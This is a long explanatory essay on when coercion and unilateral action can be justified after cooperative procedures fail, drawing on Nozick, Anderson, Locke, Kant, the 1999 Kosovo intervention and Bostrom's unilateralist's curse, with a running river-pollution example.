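# Justified coercion and unilateral action when cooperative procedures fail

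## What coercion and unilateral action are, and how a cooperative procedure fails

Coercion means getting someone to do or not do something by force or by a credible threat of harm. People act unilaterally when they do something that seriously affects others without those others' agreement or authorisation from a body that represents them. Both are easy to condemn while people have a cooperative procedure, meaning an agreed way of deciding together, such as a negotiation, a vote, a court or a treaty body. Political philosophers, lawyers and theorists of war have long disagreed about what limits still apply once that procedure has failed. The problem arises between states and, more recently, among the companies and governments that deal with advanced AI, but it is easiest to see on a small scale.

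Suppose four households drink from a river, and a fifth, upstream, belongs to Ames, who runs a tannery and empties its waste into the water. The four ask him to stop, meet him three times, bring water tests and offer to pay half the cost of a settling tank. Ames agrees that the water is bad but keeps dumping. Berg, one of the four, now wants to chain the gate on a lane that Ames's customers have a right to use, and to keep it chained until he gives in. She may well be right about the water, but that does not settle whether she may chain the gate, whether the other three should have a say, how sure she has to be, or what she would owe Ames if she turned out to be wrong.

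### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern discussion of coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who tried to state exactly when one person, P, coerces another, Q. In the slightly simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some act A;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
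3. the claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do A;
6. part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose Berg tells Ames that she will chain the gate if he empties his vats again. He believes her and stops, partly to keep the lane open. She has coerced him. If he had stopped only because his daughter fell ill from the water, condition 6 would not be met. If he had emptied the vats anyway, Berg would have attempted coercion and failed. Most theorists accept that last result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some focus on what the coercer does, since success may depend only on the target's mood that day. The minority view is better for questions of justification, because Berg has to justify her threat when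 she makes it, before she knows whether it will work.

The list does not yet separate threats from offers. Berg could promise to pay for the whole tank if and only if Ames stops dumping, and that would also make dumping less attractive than stopping. The difference is that refusing a threat would leave a person worse off than some baseline, while refusing an offer would not. If Ames turns down the money, he has no new tank, just as before, but if he defies the threat, he faces a chained gate that is normally open.

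Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean what one would predict or what morality requires. These meanings give different results in his example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, then proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to the predicted baseline, since the slave stands to gain by it, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, since nobody may beat him in the first place. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, which has no beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

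The same split would appear on the river if Ames, after twenty years of dumping, proposed to stop in return for a yearly fee. Compared with the last twenty years, the proposal is an offer, but anyone who thinks the four have a right to clean water will call it extortion. Both sides of a broken negotiation can therefore sincerely describe their own proposals as offers and the other side's as threats.

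Whether a demand is coercive can depend on the moral baseline, as a pair of cases in *Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) shows. Two pharmacists each demand $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs. One runs a private shop and charges a fair price. The other is publicly funded and has a duty to provide the medicine for free. The customer faces the same choice in both shops, but only the second pharmacist seems to coerce, because the customer already had a right to the medicine there. Many philosophers have concluded that a threat must be wrongful to count as coercion.

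That conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to know when coercion is justifiable. If Berg is entitled to chain the gate, her threat does not leave Ames worse off than he ought to be, so it is not coercion. William Edmundson, a legal philosopher, reasons the same way about a just state's threats to punish. "Justified coercion" then becomes a contradiction in terms. Some theorists avoid the contradiction by requiring only that the threatened act be of a kind that is wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it. It seems simpler to identify coercion without judging it, and then ask whether it is justified.

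### Coercion as enforcement

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) proposes a definition that makes this possible. (Anderson also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, so its account of the dispute comes from one of the parties.) He starts from the coercer's power rather than the pressure the target feels. He defines coercion as using power over someone to determine, through enforceable constraints, what that person will or will not do. His model cases are force, violence and threats of either. The coercer creates a difference in power, for example by taking up arms, or uses an existing one, such as that between a police officer and a citizen. The coercer then disables the other person or threatens to.

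This brings back cases that Nozick left out. Kiener's *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which moves or confines a body, from volitional coercion, which works through the victim's own choice. Nozick analysed only the volitional kind. If Berg locks Ames in his shed, Ames chooses nothing, so Nozick's conditions do not apply. For Anderson, the locked shed is as clear a case of coercion as any. He also counts a law against murder as coercive, even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway. Bluffs count too, because the bluffer relies on the reputation of people who carried out similar threats in the past.

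Anderson distinguishes coercion from pure defence. If the four households fit filters to their own intake pipes, that is pure defence, because they block Ames's waste without reducing his ability to act. Anderson thinks a threat to disable an attacker, however, is coercion, of a kind that the law ordinarily authorises.

The account has difficulty with kidnapping, where the kidnapper has power over the hostage but makes his demand of the family. When the family simply act as the hostage's agents, Anderson sees no need to count them as coerced, since the hostage is the one coerced. When they act on their own behalf, the kidnapper coerces them if they have an obligation to protect the hostage, but not if they merely love him. Anderson concedes that this may omit some cases that look like coercion. The account also shares a weakness with all definitions of coercion that avoid moral terms. As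 Kiener notes, philosophers who define coercion this way often admit that they cannot directly explain when it makes an agreement void. This weakness matters little when the question is whether the coercer acted rightly. Defining coercion plainly as force or a credible threat of harm can combine Nozick's analysis of how threats work with Anderson's inclusion of force, without making a moral judgment part of the definition.

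### What coercion is not

When the four show Ames their water tests, they are persuading him, giving him reasons that hold whether or not they mention them. John Stuart Mill distinguished persuasion from compulsion in *On Liberty*, writing that a person's own good can be a reason for "persuading him, or entreating him, but not for compelling him". A true warning also counts as persuasion. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, imagines someone who tells you of a third man's plan to attack you. The news may put great pressure on you, but the speaker did not create the danger and has probably done you a favour by reporting it. If he invents the danger, he is manipulating you, which is a different wrong because it works by deceit rather than by power over you.

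A warning is harder to distinguish from a threat when the speaker controls the event he is warning about. A university handout on Nozick's essay, *Coercion* (2026), describes an employer who really would rather close the firm than deal with a union, and who says so before the vote to influence it. It is disputed whether he is warning or threatening.

Competition can ruin a person without coercing him. A rival tanner who takes all of Ames's customers doesn't make a demand or lock a gate. Refusing to deal is usually innocent too. The four may stop buying leather from Ames, and may tell him why, because he has no claim on their custom. But a refusal can be coercive when the person refusing owes what he withholds, as Garnett's public pharmacist owed the medicine. Anderson adds the case of a monopolist, or a few people who collude, with control over something like food, water, land or banking,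 who by refusing could shut a person out of most of what he might want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher David Zimmerman, in which an employer offers a destitute man on an island a pittance for his labour while preventing anyone from building boats. Zimmerman calls the offer itself coercive, though one could equally say that the coercion lies in preventing the boat-building.

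### Acting alone

People often confuse coercion with unilateral action, perhaps because a threat from a self-appointed enforcer is both. Either can occur without the other, as four possible events on the river show.

| | Unilateral | Not unilateral |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercive** | Berg chains the gate on her own authority until Ames stops | A court with authority over all five households threatens Ames with a fine |
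| **Not coercive** | Berg tips a neutralising chemical into the river at night and changes everyone's water | The five households agree to build a settling tank and share the cost |

Berg's chemical forces nobody to do anything, and it may work, but she has made a decision about other people's drinking water that was not hers to make. Japa Pallikkathayil, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, holds that people who coerce impermissibly are trying to settle something on another person's behalf without being entitled to. That description fits Berg's use of the chemical almost as well as it fits chaining the gate. A group can also act unilaterally. If the four agree among themselves to chain the gate, they act unilaterally towards Ames unless he has accepted a rule under which four votes bind the fifth person.

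### Five ways for a procedure to fail

A cooperative procedure may be absent, blocked, too slow, captured, or ignored by the people it should bind. Some of these failures leave more of the shared decision-making intact than others, and a reasonable rule of thumb is that whoever steps in should replace only what is missing.

When Ames ignores a procedure that worked, little is missing except his compliance. Suppose all five households set up a river board, the board heard Ames and ordered him to stop dumping, and he dumps anyway. The order settles what he must do. Whoever enforces it can point to a standard that Ames helped to make, and should not add demands of her own.

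Now suppose the board is too slow, because it meets in June and Ames empties his vats in April. This supports a temporary measure that keeps things as they are until June and then gives way to whatever the board decides. Berg could plug the pipe for two months, but she could not pull down the tannery on these grounds.

A blocked board meets but cannot decide, because its rules require unanimity and Ames votes no every time. Whether he is abusing his veto depends largely on what it is for. If the founders gave each household a veto to protect it from the others, they meant it to stop some decisions, and using it is not an abuse. Ames's use of it to shield his own waste from any scrutiny is harder to defend. Even then, the other four can try other steps before anyone forces him, such as taking the matter to another forum or acting together on what they themselves control.

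Capture is the most difficult failure to establish. The board rules promptly, but Ames pays its chairman, so its rulings have no more authority than Ames has. Every loser is tempted to think the judge was bribed, so a charge of capture needs evidence other than the ruling itself, such as the payments or the chairman's refusal to hear certain witnesses. Even if the charge is sound, replacing the chairman should be tried well before Berg acts as judge.

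Where no board ever existed, the households have not jointly decided anything, even what counts as pollution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* describes a similar situation between states, which have no central authority to supply predictable and enforceable rules and usually know much less about one another's motives and abilities than citizens under a common law do. Immanuel Kant thought that people in this situation may compel one another to join a common legal order, because no judge among them is competent to give a binding verdict. If he was right, the lack of a procedure is a strong reason to create one and a weaker reason for a household to impose its own answer about the river.

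A procedure that works may still go against one side. Suppose the board hears everyone, reads the tests and allows Ames a small discharge. The four, who think the limit is far too high, have lost, but the board has not failed. They might ask whether they would have called it broken if the same people, on the same evidence and under the same rules, had found for them. The political theorist Andrew Lister, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, explains why such losses can bind. He argues that people can reasonably accept a way of deciding as a package even though each would reject some of its results, because hardly any results would survive if each needed everyone's assent. The losers may appeal, protest and campaign. They may also argue that the permitted discharge will kill someone and that no vote could oblige them to put up with that. That argument is serious,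 but it rests on the gravity of the harm, so they should make it on that ground, without pretending that the board failed.

### The presumption against coercion

Most philosophers hold that coercion is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Berg therefore has to justify chaining the gate, and Ames does not have to show why she should leave him alone.

Part of the reason is autonomy, a person's control over his own decisions. Charles Larmore, a liberal philosopher, argues that people can think and act on reasons, and that someone who secures compliance by threat alone fails to engage that capacity. This loss remains even when the coercion is justified. Garnett distinguishes coercion's being wrong from its being bad for the person coerced, and compares the case to parents who make a child eat her broccoli. They may be justified, but the child still loses the good of deciding for herself.

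Another reason is equality. To coerce Ames, Berg needs power over him, and she can use that power in disputes that have nothing to do with the river. Once she has learned that the gate works, she can use it again to get her way about his fence, his noise or his vote on the board. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination. Ames has to take Berg's wishes into account even in years when she doesn't use the gate.

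Berg may also be wrong about the source of the pollution or about how closing the lane will affect Ames's workers, and she is judging a case in which she is a party. If she were trying to persuade Ames, he could answer her, and a good answer would stop her, but chaining the gate closes the lane even if she is mistaken.

Several philosophers doubt that the presumption deserves the weight it is given, at least when a state does the coercing. Lister points out that states often use coercion to suppress private coercion, so a state that coerces less may leave its citizens more coerced overall. Colin Bird argues that the state must justify its decisions to citizens because it acts in the name of all of them, whether or not it coerces anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coercion, if defined without moral terms, may not be wrong in itself, but only a powerful means that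 invites abuse and always deserves scrutiny.

These doubts help a legitimate state far more than they help Berg. Lister's case for accepting particular impositions depends on a process that everyone has reason to accept, and Berg has no such process when the procedure has failed. If Bird is right, the burden of justification applies to more than coercion, since Berg's midnight chemical also makes a decision for people who never asked her to. The burden varies from case to case. Four households that hold a board order Ames has openly defied have already met much of it, while Berg, with one water test and a chain, has met almost none of it.

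## Who may use coercion when no common authority can act

If no court or board has authority over Ames and Berg, it is unclear who may enforce anything between them. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century writers called this situation the state of nature. They had kings in mind as much as households, because kings had no common judge either. John Locke thought that anyone in a state of nature may enforce the law of nature against anyone else. Immanuel Kant thought that people there may force one another to set up a common authority, but to do little else. Robert Nozick later started from Locke's view and asked what people may do when they distrust one another's ways of judging.

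### Locke: anyone may enforce the law

Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), describes people who need nobody's permission for what they do, so long as they keep to the law of nature. They are also equals, and none has more jurisdiction than another. He derives a right of enforcement from this in four steps:

1. The law of nature forbids people to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions.
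2. That law would be useless if nobody had the power to enforce it, so somebody has that power.
3. By nature, nobody has authority over anybody else.
4. So if one person may enforce the law, everyone may.

Locke admits that this doctrine will seem strange. His best argument for it is that a king who hangs a foreigner for murder cannot rest his right on his own statutes, because the foreigner never agreed to live under them. The king must be using a right that people have against each other simply as people. Step 4 is still open to doubt, because victims might have a special standing to enforce the law without having authority over anyone. In that case, Berg could enforce the law over the poisoned river, but a stranger could not.

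Locke holds that without a common authority, anyone may punish an offender in proportion to the offence, to restrain him and deter others, but only the injured person may claim reparation. If Ames's waste kills Berg's cattle, a stranger may punish Ames but may not collect the price of the cattle or excuse Ames from paying it.

One objection is that people are bad judges in their own cause, because they favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish too hard. Locke concedes this and offers civil government as the remedy. It supplies a settled law, an impartial judge and enough power to carry out a just sentence, all of which the state of nature lacks. He adds that absolute monarchy does not solve the problem, because the monarch still judges his own case and has a multitude at his command.

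A common judge ends private enforcement only while he acts as a judge. If a court is open but plainly perverts justice to shield the wrongdoer, Locke thinks the parties are at war again and the victim may "appeal to heaven", which means to take up arms and answer to God for it. This covers the captured river board, whose chairman is in Ames's pay. Locke warns that whoever makes the appeal had better be sure he is in the right, but both sides in a feud usually are sure.

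### Kant: people may compel one another to accept a common judge

Kant's objection to private enforcement would stand even if everyone were fair. It grows out of what he called Right, which *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2025) describes as a condition among people who live on a finite surface and cannot avoid one another. In that condition each is as free to set his own ends as the same freedom for everyone else allows. Coercion looks like the opposite of this, and Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), uses the word for any restriction of freedom through another's arbitrary will. His *Doctrine of Right* (1797) explains how coercion can nevertheless be rightful:

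1. A wrong is a hindrance to someone's freedom under laws that hold for everyone.
2. Coercion that opposes the wrong hinders that hindrance.
3. Whatever hinders a hindrance to freedom is consistent with freedom.
4. So anyone who has a right also has the authority to coerce a person who violates it.

If Ames locks Berg in a shed, she may break the door and push him aside, and he loses nothing he was entitled to. This case is easy because nobody doubts that Berg has a right to her own body. The river case is harder because how much waste counts as a wrong depends on what each household owns and what it may do with the water, and neither household can determine this simply by looking. If Berg declares a limit, she would be imposing a new obligation on Ames, and Kant denies that she can do this. In his view, a unilateral will, meaning one person's choice, cannot serve as a coercive law for everyone,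 because people who are equally free have no authority to bind one another merely by choosing. Only a will that includes all of them could make such a law.

Ripstein (2009) explains in *Force and Freedom* that governments face the same difficulty. Some person or group has to formulate, apply and enforce a law. Each task involves a choice, and someone must show how the power to make that choice is compatible with the freedom of the people it binds.

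Kant therefore differs from Locke about what is wrong with a self-appointed judge. Suppose Berg is a perfectly honest chemist who owns no cattle and asks only for a safe limit. Locke would have little objection. Kant would still say that the limit is only hers, and that Ames, who may be just as honest, has an equal right to act on his own view. Until they have a common judge, their holdings are provisional, which means that they may defend them but nobody has finally settled what belongs to whom.

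People who cannot avoid one another therefore do wrong by insisting on remaining without a judge. Each may compel the others to enter a lawful condition, which has public laws, courts and the power to enforce their decisions. Berg may force Ames to come before a board and abide by its rulings, but may not force her own limit on him. But somebody must found the board and choose its first members, and that looks unilateral too. A Kantian can answer that the founder is trying to end private judgement, including her own, though this answer works only if she submits to the board.

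Once the authority exists, Kant is much stricter than Locke. He denies subjects any right to resist the sovereign, even under unjust laws, and leaves them freedom of the press as their means of complaint. This is hard to accept when the authority is thoroughly captured. A Kantian who wants to allow resistance has to argue that a ruler can rule so badly that no lawful condition remains, and Kant offers little help with that argument.

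### Why Kant hesitates over states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant does not let states force each other into a world state, even though they too are in a state of nature, having no common judge. He says that states already have a lawful constitution internally, and have therefore outgrown the right of others to coerce them into a wider one. A state forced into a world republic may lose the laws and courts that its citizens already live under, whereas a person forced out of the state of nature loses only lawless freedom.

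Kant also has a practical worry that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, and that a single power that absorbed the others would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. So he settles for a voluntary league, which keeps the peace without public coercive laws over its members. He also forbids states to interfere by force in one another's constitutions. If rebellion has split a state in two, outsiders may help one side, but while the struggle is still undecided, their interference violates the rights of an independent people.

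The hesitation leaves a gap, because Kant protects states for giving their people a lawful condition, and some states deprive part of their population of it. He discusses the "unjust enemy", a state whose declared will follows a rule that would make peace among nations impossible if other states followed it too. States that feel threatened by it may unite against it, but they may not divide its territory among themselves. This permission concerns danger to other states, so it gives the people inside the unjust state no clear claim to outside help.

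### Nozick: risky procedures and what they cost

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state against anarchists who think any state must violate rights. Nozick starts from the premise that what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a state. He imagines people with Locke's natural rights who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate an area, but a few "independents" go on enforcing their own rights, and Nozick asks whether the agency may stop them.

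People gain no new permissions by forming a group. The agency's rights must consist entirely of rights that its individual clients already had. If no single client may forbid Berg to act, no number of clients may forbid him together. But clients do have a right to defend themselves against unreliable or unfair ways of deciding guilt. An independent who reads tea leaves to decide whom to punish exposes everyone to a risk of wrongful punishment, so anyone may stop him.

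It is hard to say how reliable a procedure must be. Nozick supposes that each person wants the least total risk of undeserved harm. Stricter safeguards lower the chance of wrongful punishment, *w*(*s*), but raise the chance of becoming a victim of crime, *v*(*s*), where *s* is the strictness of the safeguards. A person who considered the two harms equally bad would choose the *s* that minimizes *w*(*s*) + *v*(*s*). But people differ in how they weigh the two harms, and some care about punishing the guilty for its own sake, so they will prefer different procedures. Nozick concludes that they must tolerate procedures close to their own and may forbid only far riskier ones.

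Nozick also limits what an enforcer may do on poor evidence. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition holds, he may not do it until he has established that the condition holds, from the best position he could feasibly be in to find out. Berg knows that chaining the gate would wrong Ames unless he is the polluter. If she chains it after one water test when she could have taken ten, she acts wrongly on this account, even if Ames turns out to be guilty. Ames may ask to see how she reached her verdict and resist if she won't show him.

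Nozick's principle of compensation requires people who forbid actions that only *might* harm others to make up for the disadvantage they impose. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, though he might have driven all his life without hitting anyone. Those who forbid him must pay the extra cost of getting about without a car. If his own car would have cost $3,000 a year and taxis cost $5,000, they owe him $2,000. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, since he loses no normal part of life. Independents who may no longer enforce their rights against the agency's clients are in the epileptic's position, because the ban leaves them defenceless against those clients. Protecting them is usually the cheapest way to compensate them, so the agency must extend its protection to them, for a reduced fee if they are poor.

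Critics have objected to the argument's use of compensation in place of consent. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation cannot remedy the infringement of procedural rights, and that such rights are incompatible with a natural right to enforce. If Berg may punish any wrongdoer on her own judgement, it is hard to see how a wrongdoer can also have a right to have her satisfy him about her methods. Nozick himself is unsure, and suggests that the punisher may be bound by this requirement even if the person punished has no such right.

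He acknowledges two further problems. First, when two groups each think their own procedure is sound and the other's is dangerous, telling them that whoever is right should prevail will not bring peace. They may also disagree about every procedure for settling the dispute. Second, the strongest agency claims only the right everyone has to stop bad enforcement, but it alone can use that right against anyone, acting on its own view of what is fair whatever others think.

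### Kosovo, 1999

All three accounts apply to the bombing of Yugoslavia by NATO, the Western military alliance. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, with a large ethnic Albanian majority. The government in Belgrade revoked Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 and policed it increasingly harshly. In 1998 the government's war against Albanian insurgents drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. That September the United Nations Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, adopted Resolution 1199, which demanded that Belgrade withdraw the units it was using to repress civilians. The Council reserved the next step for itself, saying it would consider further measures if Belgrade did not comply.

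The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Russia and China made clear that they would not accept an authorisation over Kosovo. After peace talks at Rambouillet failed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without a Council mandate and continued for 78 days. Yugoslavia then withdrew its forces from Kosovo, and the Council put the territory under UN administration.

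To rely on Locke's doctrine, NATO had to claim that the Security Council was denying a remedy by perverting justice. Locke held that independent governments are in a state of nature with one another, and that anyone there may punish a serious wrong, including one done to strangers. But Yugoslavia and the NATO states had all accepted the UN Charter, which looks like an agreement to give up private enforcement, at least in part. NATO was also judging a case in which its own members had an interest, since they feared a large influx of refugees and had staked the alliance's credibility on their threats.

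NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia violated Kant's ban on interference, because the country had not split into two states and the struggle was undecided. One could use the gap in Kant's argument to defend NATO on Kantian grounds, by arguing that a government that drives out part of its own people gives them no lawful condition, so they lose little if outsiders override it. Even then, NATO could rightfully compel only a return to public authority. The June 1999 settlement under the UN comes fairly close to that. The text NATO's members had proposed at Rambouillet went further, because an annex would have given NATO personnel free passage throughout Yugoslavia.

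On Nozick's view, anyone may help an unwilling victim whose rights are under threat, and the enforcer's evidence matters a great deal. NATO had better evidence than most enforcers, since more than a thousand unarmed international observers had been in Kosovo until four days before the bombing. The civilian deaths are harder to justify. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, counted about 500 from NATO's bombs. NATO crossed these civilians' boundaries outright rather than restricting their risky conduct, so a payment for disadvantage doesn't cover their case, and nobody can compensate the dead. Under the principle of compensation, NATO did owe protection to Kosovo's Serbs, because it had removed the only protection they had by forcing out the Yugoslav army and police. In the months after the war many Serbs and Roma fled revenge attacks that NATO's peacekeepers failed to prevent.

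### Illegal but legitimate

The best-known verdict is in the *Kosovo Report* (2000) by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel set up on the initiative of the Swedish prime minister. The report called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the Commission thought it justified because diplomatic options had run out and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's population from a long oppression.

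It did not offer this as a general permission. It proposed three threshold conditions for any future intervention:

- People are suffering severe and sustained violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or great harm because their state has collapsed.
- The overriding aim, at every stage, is to protect them directly.
- The chosen method is reasonably likely to end the catastrophe quickly, and the interveners take care to protect civilians and do not punish or retaliate.

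It added eight considerations that affect how legitimate an intervention is. The interveners should have made a serious attempt at a peaceful solution and tried measures short of war. They should act collectively, keep to the laws of war more strictly than in an ordinary conflict, seek no territory or economic gain, leave as soon as they can and pay for reconstruction. No principal organ of the UN should have condemned the action. Interveners do not always have to go to the Council first, and a veto, or the reasonable expectation of one, need not rule out intervention.

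NATO's record against this list is mixed. The Commission denied that the bombing provoked the attacks on Kosovo Albanians that followed, but found that it created conditions in which Belgrade could carry them out, and the campaign failed to prevent mass expulsions. The Commission's verdict therefore depends heavily on how the war ended. If the refugees had never gone home, the same decision, made on the same evidence, would have looked far worse. A historian can reasonably judge the decision by its outcome, but a government choosing whether to bomb in March 1999 did not know what the outcome would be.

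Many critics object that the verdict gives strong states a license to use force. Any state can say that its cause is legitimate, but only a few can bomb another country for eleven weeks without fear of retaliation, and nobody proposed to treat Russia in this way over Chechnya. These few states are like Nozick's dominant agency on a larger scale. The Commission's safeguards also constrain powerful states less than others. NATO passes the test of not having been condemned by a UN organ, since the Security Council voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed demand to stop the bombing. But the United States, Britain and France, all NATO members, could have vetoed the demand had it won a majority, a protection that a weaker coalition would have lacked.

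Other states can also cite an exception as a precedent, even when its first users describe it as unique. At a press conference in January 2006, Vladimir Putin called for universal principles and asked why Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, should not have independence if Kosovo could. Russia recognised both in 2008, after a war with Georgia. His argument concerned statehood, not the bombing, and he might well have acted the same way without Kosovo as a precedent.

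Defenders of the verdict reply that requiring the Council's approval also favours the strong, because five states can shield themselves and their friends from any enforcement. A veto can be an abuse of procedure, and the same test applies to Russia and Ames. The UN's founders meant the veto partly to keep the Council from starting wars that a great power opposed, and Russia's opposition to bombing a friendly country fits that purpose well. But Russia had agreed that Belgrade must stop, and then ruled out the only means that NATO thought would make it stop, which looks more like protection from scrutiny.

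The reply has some force, but it establishes less than NATO needed. If the veto was abused, the Council's silence was not a judgement in Belgrade's favour, but it does not follow that the right to decide passed to nineteen allied governments when other bodies might have represented more of the world. A claim that an illegal action is legitimate is also more credible when the actor has sought authorisation and been refused than when it has chosen not to ask. NATO never put an authorisation to a vote in the Council, and it did not go to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. A recorded majority in either body would not have made the bombing legal under the usual reading of the Charter, but it would have tested NATO's claim that only an obstructive minority stood in its way.

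### Claiming to act for others

NATO said it was acting for the Kosovo Albanians, whose delegation had signed the Rambouillet text six days before the bombing. Such a signature matters a good deal for Nozick, because an agent has only the rights its clients transfer to it and has no right to rescue people who are content with how others are treating them. An actor who claims to speak for victims should therefore find out whether they want its help, and should do for them only what they could rightfully do for themselves. It must also show its evidence to those it coerces and protect the people it leaves defenceless.

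Locke requires less consent, since he lets a stranger punish a wrong uninvited. But the stranger must be able to name a law that was broken and accept that others may enforce it against him on the same terms. He must also let the victims decide whether to claim or forgive reparation. Of these conditions, NATO's governments would have found it hardest to accept enforcement against themselves, as great powers generally do.

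On Kant's view, the Albanians' signature could not authorise anyone to decide Kosovo's future for its Serb residents. On this view, an actor in NATO's position may fend off violence and insist on a common authority, but it must treat whatever it imposes in the meantime as provisional and submit its own conduct to that authority's judgment once it exists. Yugoslavia took ten NATO members to the International Court of Justice in April 1999. The Court eventually dismissed every case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the bombing was lawful.

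## The risk of error when any one of many can act alone

Locke required anyone who takes up arms to be sure of their cause, but such certainty is less reassuring when many other people could have done the same thing and did not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when well-meaning people can each act alone, someone will do harm too often, even if they are all honest and competent. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

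Suppose all five households on the river, including Ames, want only clean water, and any of them could pour Berg's neutralising chemical into the river. Each household independently estimates how much good the chemical would do. Some estimates are too high and some too low, with no overall bias. A household uses the chemical if its estimate is above zero. Even if four households decide against it, the fifth can still use it, so whether the chemical goes into the river depends on the most optimistic estimate.

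In the model, an act has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* actors sees *V* plus an independent random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of those errors. If *V* is negative, one actor mistakes the act for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A household wrongly decides to treat the river only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one treats the river about 58% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Under the same assumptions, the probability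 that at least one does so is 97%.

The same thing happens in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. The highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth, and so pays too much.

Some real cases seem to fit this pattern. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two European rabbits for sport, as many others could have done. Rabbits became the country's most hated pest. A more disputed case is the synthesis of horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, which a Canadian team published in January 2018. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the paper made it easier to build smallpox from scratch and that its benefits did not justify this. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether it was a case of the unilateralist's curse. That depends on whether other teams had considered the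 work and held back because they thought it too dangerous. If they merely lacked the money or interest, the publication may still have been a mistake, but not an example of the curse.

### A veto has the same fault

Now suppose that the chemical would do good, with a true value of +1, but the supplier will deliver only if all five households sign. Any household that underestimates the benefit can stop the delivery. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, so at least one household blocks the delivery about 58% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors treat the lone veto as part of the curse and give the UN Security Council as an example.

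Other rules between these two require two, three or four households to agree. The table shows the chance of each mistake under the same assumptions.

| Households that must agree | Harmful act (true value −1) goes ahead | Good act (true value +1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five | 0.01% | 58% |

A simple majority does well here because acting wrongly and refusing wrongly are equally bad. If a wrong act would be far worse than a wrong refusal, as with starting a war, it makes sense to require a larger majority. If the act would do little harm and is easy to undo, letting anyone try it may be better than holding a vote.

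Treaties tend to combine both faults. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on binding agreements, observes that an agreement between states needs every party's signature to form, but almost any party may later withdraw alone. So one state that is too pessimistic about a good agreement can block it, and one that becomes too pessimistic later can withdraw.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways to comply with it. When people acting for the common good can each act or block an action alone, they should become less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the expected excess of lone acts or vetoes. Despite its name, the principle does not require anyone to believe what the majority believes.

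The obvious remedy is to talk. If the five households pool their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, they treat the river wrongly only about 1% of the time. But they have to know who the others are and have time to consult them. Sometimes people cannot share the evidence without doing the thing in dispute, as when scientists disagree about whether to release a dangerous finding. Talking may also fail to produce agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality, but real disputants rarely meet those conditions.

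A household that cannot consult others can require a higher estimated value before it acts. Suppose that the true values of possible acts are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation 1. A lone actor should then go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0. With two possible actors the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. For four households, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one carries out a harmful act of value −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a good act of value +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. To set the threshold correctly, each household must know roughly how many others could act, how good their information is, and that they are using the same rule. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that most people could manage the calculation, and few real choices have a value that is given as a single number.

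The remaining remedy is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or as they put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help, because it brings the risk back from 58% to one person's 16%. They suggest three more acceptable norms:

1. Defer to existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone deferred to them.
2. Press for a majority vote among those able to act, and abide by the result.
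3. If no vote is possible, act only if you judge that a majority would have voted for it.

The first norm is the easiest to adopt, but it can fail badly between countries. If every scientist obeys national law and no international law applies, the most permissive country decides for the world. The second requires a lot of communication. American microbiologists came close to following it in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. The third needs no communication, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so they may imagine a majority that does not exist.

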